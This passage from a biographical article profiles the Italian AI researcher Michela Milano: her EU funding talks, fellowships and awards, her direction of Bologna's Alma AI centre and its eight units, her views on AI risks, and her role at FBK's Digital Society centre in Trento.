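Much of the talk was about money. The Commission was to invest €1.5 billion in AI from 2018 to 2020. For 2021 to 2027 it planned another €2.5 billion for AI in a programme called Digital Europe, and about €100 billion for Horizon Europe, which covers all fields of research. About €53 billion of the Horizon Europe money was for "global challenges and industrial competitiveness", a heading that included AI among many other subjects. The slides contain no criticism of these plans and no proposal of her own.

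They also describe the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members: 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. O'Sullivan, then EurAI's president, was a vice-chair. Milano's CV lists only the Italian group, but the two are easy to confuse because the CV calls that one "high level" too.

She gave the second talk in 2022 to GARR, Italy's data network for universities and research. According to her abstract (*Intelligenza Artificiale*), she planned to give an overview of European AI projects and future funding calls, then discuss the Italian strategy. She described the strategy as actions to help industry and the public sector adopt AI and to strengthen the research community. She also planned to discuss the barriers to wide use of AI in industry, but the abstract doesn't list them. This is the closest either talk comes to an assessment of her own,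 and it concerns industry more than government policy. She had some experience with this, since her spin-off MindIT had sold AI software to manufacturers.

### Fellowships, academies and awards

EurAI elected Milano a Fellow in 2021. According to her CV, the honour goes to "the top 3% of European Researchers in AI", but this misstates the rule. EurAI's *Call for Nominations* for that year caps the number of Fellows at 3% of the combined membership of its national societies, and EurAI does not rank every researcher in Europe to choose them. A national society or two existing Fellows from different countries can nominate a candidate, with three letters of reference, and a committee uses its own judgement to decide.

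Most Fellows earn the title for research, but leadership in EurAI also counts. Nominations for 2021 closed on 12 April, three months after Milano says her deputy presidency ended. Her service may have helped, though her publications alone would have been reasonable grounds for the title.

The year before, she became a Fellow of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning researchers. ELLIS assesses nominees on criteria that include papers at leading conferences, citations, prizes and grants, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Milano's CV lists 5,090 total citations and a Google Scholar h-index of 38, meaning that 38 of her papers have at least 38 citations each.

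She has also been a member of the Academy of Sciences of the Institute of Bologna, founded in 1690, since 2021. FBK calls it simply "the Academy of Sciences", which could suggest a national body. She has been a member of the Accademia di Ingegneria e Tecnologia (Academy of Engineering and Technology) since 2024.

Google has funded her research twice, and biographies tend to list both grants among her honours. A Focused Grant of €37,200 for 2012 and 2013 supported work on heat-aware scheduling for chips, and a Faculty Research Award in 2016 provided €50,000 for combining deep learning with combinatorial optimization. Both grants are small compared with the more than €18 million in funding that her CV attributes mainly to competitive public projects.

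Milano's first research prize after her student years was AI*IA's Marco Somalvico award for the best young AI researcher in Italy, which she won in 2004. In 2015 a paper of hers on "global system science" was one of three that AAAI honoured in a track for new research directions. Another, on predicting the power use of supercomputer jobs, won the 2016 Gauss Award, which Germany's national supercomputing centres sponsor.

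## Directing Alma AI and the Digital Society centre in Trento

The University of Bologna founded Alma AI by a decree of 19 December 2019, and Milano was its first director. The centre, whose full name is the Alma Mater Research Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also uses the name Alma Human AI. Its purpose is to connect the university's ordinary departments, where its members work. The participating departments are listed in an annex to its regulation, *Allegato 1 al Regolamento del Centro Interdipartimentale Alma Mater Research Institute*, and include the arts, modern languages and psychology as well as mathematics, physics and chemistry.

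Under the regulation, which the university revised in July 2025, members elect the director for three years and can renew the term once. The head of a participating department cannot be director, probably because department heads or their delegates already sit on the centre's board with the director and a deputy. The director chairs a smaller council, which also includes the deputy and the heads of the centre's eight scientific units. The director can also consult an advisory scientific committee.

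The table lists the unit heads as of 2 January 2026, from the University of Bologna's *Organisation*. The subjects come from Milano's description in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2021 University of Bologna interview.

| Unit | Head | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundations of AI | Ugo Dal Lago | New algorithms and techniques |
| AI and Hard Sciences | Daniele Bonacorsi | Mathematics and physics, including simulation |
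| Humanistic AI | Aldo Gangemi | AI and the humanities, such as language analysis |
| AI for Industry | Andrea Acquaviva | Logistics, recruitment, production, maintenance |
| AI and High Performance Computing | Luca Benini | Hardware for AI, and AI that saves energy |
| AI for Health and Well-being | Fabio Piscaglia | Medical imaging, patient risk, personalised treatment |
| AI for Law and Governance | Monica Palmirani | Compliance with laws, conflicts between regulations |
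| AI and Education | Chiara Panciroli | Online learning and teaching methods |

Benini is the chip specialist Milano had worked with on scheduling and heat. The law unit is older than the centre and grew out of CIRSFID, a Bologna research centre for legal history, philosophy and computing.

### How big the centre is

The earliest figures are in the University of Bologna's *Presentation*, which probably dates from early 2020, since it covers projects up to 2019 and describes a 2020 event as upcoming. Milano gave a higher number in the 2021 interview, and her 2022 speaker biography for GARR, the research network, has a lower one.

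| Date | People | Departments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probably early 2020 | More than 300 researchers | 26 |
| June 2021 | More than 500, including doctoral students and research fellows | Not given |
| 2022 | More than 400 researchers and professors | 27 |

The apparent drop after 2021 is probably due to a difference in counting, because the 2022 figure leaves out doctoral students. All three figures are counts of people at the university who do research on AI or with it. They are not staff numbers and are a poor guide to how many people were active in the centre.

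The *Presentation* page also credits Alma AI with more than 180 projects and contracts worth €49 million. That money covers 2014 to 2019, and the university founded the centre twelve days before the end of 2019, so nearly all of it reflects work the departments did before Milano became director. The seven grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers through a Europe-wide competition, also predate the centre. The centre listed seven at the start, and in June 2021 Milano still counted seven winners among its members.

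### The first year

Milano was director by 4 June 2021, when the university published the interview, and most likely took office in 2020. The interviewer puts the start of the centre about a year before the interview, several months after the founding decree.

Milano said the centre was meant, first, to connect people who did related work without knowing each other. It was also meant to help the university win regional, national and European funding, work with companies and explain AI to the public. Connecting researchers from different disciplines was hard, she said, because they often found that "we speak completely different languages" about the same concept. During the pandemic the centre started a series of informal talks, WednesdAI, and workshops on shared themes to help them talk to each other.

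She also thought Bologna was a good place to do this because the city had about 30 years of AI teaching and research behind it and, by her estimate, about 70% of Italy's supercomputing power. Most of that power is at Cineca, a computing consortium owned largely by universities, and at the National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN).

Her list of first-year results consists mostly of agreements, at different stages:

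- The centre had signed one with the Rizzoli Orthopaedic Institute for a joint laboratory on using medical data while protecting patients' privacy.
- It had another with the health authority of Bologna's Sant'Orsola hospital, on logistics.
- It was still "entering into an agreement" with INFN on computing and the hard sciences, including shared use of INFN's machines.
- It was setting up collaborations with Cineca and with the National Research Council.

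The INFN agreement seems to have been slow. The *Presentation* page described a joint research unit with INFN as being worked out, and more than a year later Milano spoke of it as still being worked out. The delay is not surprising for two large public bodies in a pandemic, but it meant the centre's link to some of the city's best computing equipment was still a plan.

In another project, the "co-innovation lab", several manufacturers would donate or lend hardware, which companies and the university's researchers would use on joint projects. In return, the manufacturers would have their machines tested and get some publicity. Milano stressed that the university would not depend on a single supplier.

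Milano also named federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data, as a current research theme. Hospitals that want to train a model together, for example, would normally have to pool their patient records. With federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since the changes can still contain some information about patients.

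Among the centre's activities outside Italy, Milano cited its part in AI4EU, the European platform for AI tools whose research agenda she had edited. Bologna coordinated a follow-up project, StairwAI, to let non-specialists search the platform in their own language. The centre was also involved in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative on AI's effects on work, ethics and daily life.

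Her role in FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a national partnership that Italy funds from its post-pandemic recovery plan, is less clear. When FBK appointed her in 2024, it described her positions in some detail but did not mention one in FAIR. The announcement also left out her EurAI and ELLIS fellowships, so the omission is only weak evidence that she had no position in FAIR.

### What Milano said about AI and its risks

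In the interview, Milano divided AI into three kinds of model built from data. A descriptive model represents a system such as a factory or an electricity grid. A predictive model forecasts how the system will behave, and a decision-making model helps someone choose what to do. Her research covers the last two, since Empirical Model Learning puts a predictive model inside a decision problem. Her examples were a mobility plan for a district, a region's energy strategy and a company's staff shifts. In each case, she said, the model should help the people who decide "without taking their place".

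When the interviewer asked about malicious uses and jobs, she named three risks, including deepfakes and autonomous weapons. She wanted more research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos, so that software can recognise them and remove false news. She was most alarmed by weapons that choose "when and whom to hit" without a human, which she called extremely dangerous. She said scientists were aware of the danger, but she did not propose a ban or any other specific measure.

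Milano cited a McKinsey report as estimating that AI would eliminate 30% of jobs by 2030. She did not name the report or mention jobs that AI might create, so the figure is not much use as an estimate of the overall effect on employment. She proposed training people throughout their working lives so that they learn to work with the new systems. This would help workers whose jobs change, but would do less for those whose jobs disappear.

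Milano also spoke about "general intelligence", meaning AI closer to human intelligence. She said there was "still a long way to go, but the direction is clear". She described this as an exciting prospect, along with Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, and in the English version of the interview she did not connect it with any danger. Her worry about losing human control was about weapons, where people would choose to give up that control.

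Milano saw practical obstacles in the data, which was often unavailable, of poor quality or private. Europe took privacy more seriously than some other parts of the world, and she wanted ways to use public and medical data without violating privacy. She also thought that Italy and Europe spent too little on AI compared with North America and Asia, and that their research was too fragmented, which was in effect the argument for her own centre.

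In the interview, Milano offered Alma AI as a partner "to study and test" the European Commission's AI regulation, because Alma AI had lawyers as well as computer scientists. The offer anticipated her later work in Trento. The Commission had proposed the regulation in April 2021, about six weeks before the interview appeared. Milano spoke of it as already introduced, but it was still a draft and did not become law until 2024.

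The centre was still working in this area in 2026. That July, the University of Bologna's *Avviso pubblico di selezione, per titoli e colloquio* (2026) advertised a one-year contract for someone to run the centre's computer systems, paying €24,000 for about 1,200 hours. The duties included work on software for checking AI systems for fairness, methods for assessing their risks, and legal databases. The contract would support projects including a laboratory with the Chinese technology company Huawei and a collaboration with the city of Ravenna.

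### Who directs Alma AI now

The same notice raises a question about Milano's position, because Andrea Omicini signed it.

Records up to January 2026 consistently list Milano as director of Alma AI. She has that title in the programme for the Accademia delle Scienze dell'Istituto di Bologna's conference on 7 November 2023, *La rivoluzione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023), and FBK also gave her that title in October 2024. The centre's page named her as director on 2 January 2026, with Antonino Rotolo, of the Department of Legal Studies, as deputy. Her University of Bologna staff page still listed her as the centre's head on 17 January.

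On 9 February 2026, Omicini signed a notice that the centre issued in the director's name. He signed the contract notice on 2 July in the same way. That notice opens with "Il Direttore" ("the Director") and ends with his name, but does not give him that title or mention Milano.

Omicini heads DISI, Milano's department, for the term 2024 to 2027, according to the University of Bologna's *Andrea Omicini*. On 5 March 2026, a month after the first notice, his university staff page, also titled *Andrea Omicini*, listed the DISI post under his name and did not mention Alma AI there. Milano's page had shown her Alma AI post in the same position. DISI is almost certainly a participating department, and if it is, the 2025 regulation bars him from being elected director while he heads it.

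Milano's time as director most likely ended in early 2026, and Omicini has probably been running the centre until it has a new director. This fits the limit of two terms fairly well. If she took office soon after the decree of December 2019, six years would have run out around the time the signatures changed. But the interview suggests that the centre started work only around the middle of 2020, and a second term counted from then would have lasted until about the middle of 2026. She could also have left before her term ended, for example because of her job in Trento.

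It is also possible that she is still director and Omicini signed for her. A brief absence is unlikely because the two notices are almost five months apart, and the deputy, Rotolo, would be the more obvious person to stand in. In July, though, Rotolo had a good reason not to sign, because he was to chair the selection panel and supervise the contract, and would have been approving a procedure he was also running.

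The main evidence that Milano is still director of Alma AI is her profile in FBK Magazine, which gave her that title on 24 June 2026. But publishers often leave biographies like this uncorrected for months or years, and a Trento foundation has little reason to follow elections at a Bologna research centre. The signed notices are better evidence of who was doing the director's work, though not of who held the title. Whether she is still formally the director remains open, and only a decree or an election result could settle it.

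### The Digital Society centre at FBK

FBK's board appointed Milano director of its Center for Digital Society on 9 October 2024, after a selection that began in June. She was also directing Alma AI at the time and kept her professorship in Bologna.

Alma AI connects several hundred people who work for departments, while the Trento centre is one of FBK's research centres. The centre had about 75 researchers when Milano was appointed. FBK had more than 643 in all in May 2026, according to its *Fondazione Bruno Kessler relaunches AI* (2026), so the centre probably had a little over a tenth of the foundation's researchers.

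The centre studies how digital technology and society affect each other. It works with companies, with public administrations on digital services, the environment and education, and with the University of Trento through joint laboratories. This subject was broader than solvers, on which Milano had spent most of her career, but the examples she gave of decision-making models in 2021 were already mostly public uses, such as transport and energy planning.

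Ferruccio Resta, FBK's president, praised her scientific background when he welcomed her, but said more about her skills as a manager. He mentioned her ability to combine disciplines and "build consensus and community", and expected her ties to Bologna to bring new collaborations. His welcome is not an independent assessment, but it suggests that her experience at Alma AI was an important reason for choosing her. Milano said she had worked with FBK researchers for years and hoped to contribute to the centre's "positioning and growth".

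The best-documented theme of her time there is AI compliance, which means ensuring that AI systems meet legal requirements. In Europe, the most important requirements are now in the AI regulation she discussed in 2021. It sets stricter duties for riskier uses, so an organisation that wants to use AI in hiring or medical care, for example, has to know which rules apply and be able to show that it follows them. A centre that works with public administrations is likely to face this problem often.

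FBK presented an "AI compliance mission" in April 2025. FBK Magazine says Milano "inspired and led" an interactive session there on methods and applications. In May 2026, the magazine asked how developers can make AI systems "reliable, ethical, and compliant with regulations". These aims are separate, since a system that a company has documented as the law requires can still make too many mistakes to be worth using.

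Her other public work in Trento has been closer to industry and training. The articles FBK Magazine lists under her profile include one on a digital skills conference that FBK held with the Italian-German Chamber of Commerce in March 2025, and another on ten years of a joint laboratory with the company Deda. The conference's subject matches her 2021 argument that workers would need to keep learning.

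Milano very probably still directs the Digital Society centre in Trento. An FBK Magazine profile described her as its director on 24 June 2026. The profile may be out of date about Bologna, but FBK is much more likely to be right about who runs its own centres. In May 2026, FBK announced that in 2027 it will replace its Center for Digital Industry with two new centres, one for machines that perceive and act in physical surroundings and the other for software engineering, testing and automated planning. It opened a search for a director of the first, but announced no change to Digital Society or its leadership.
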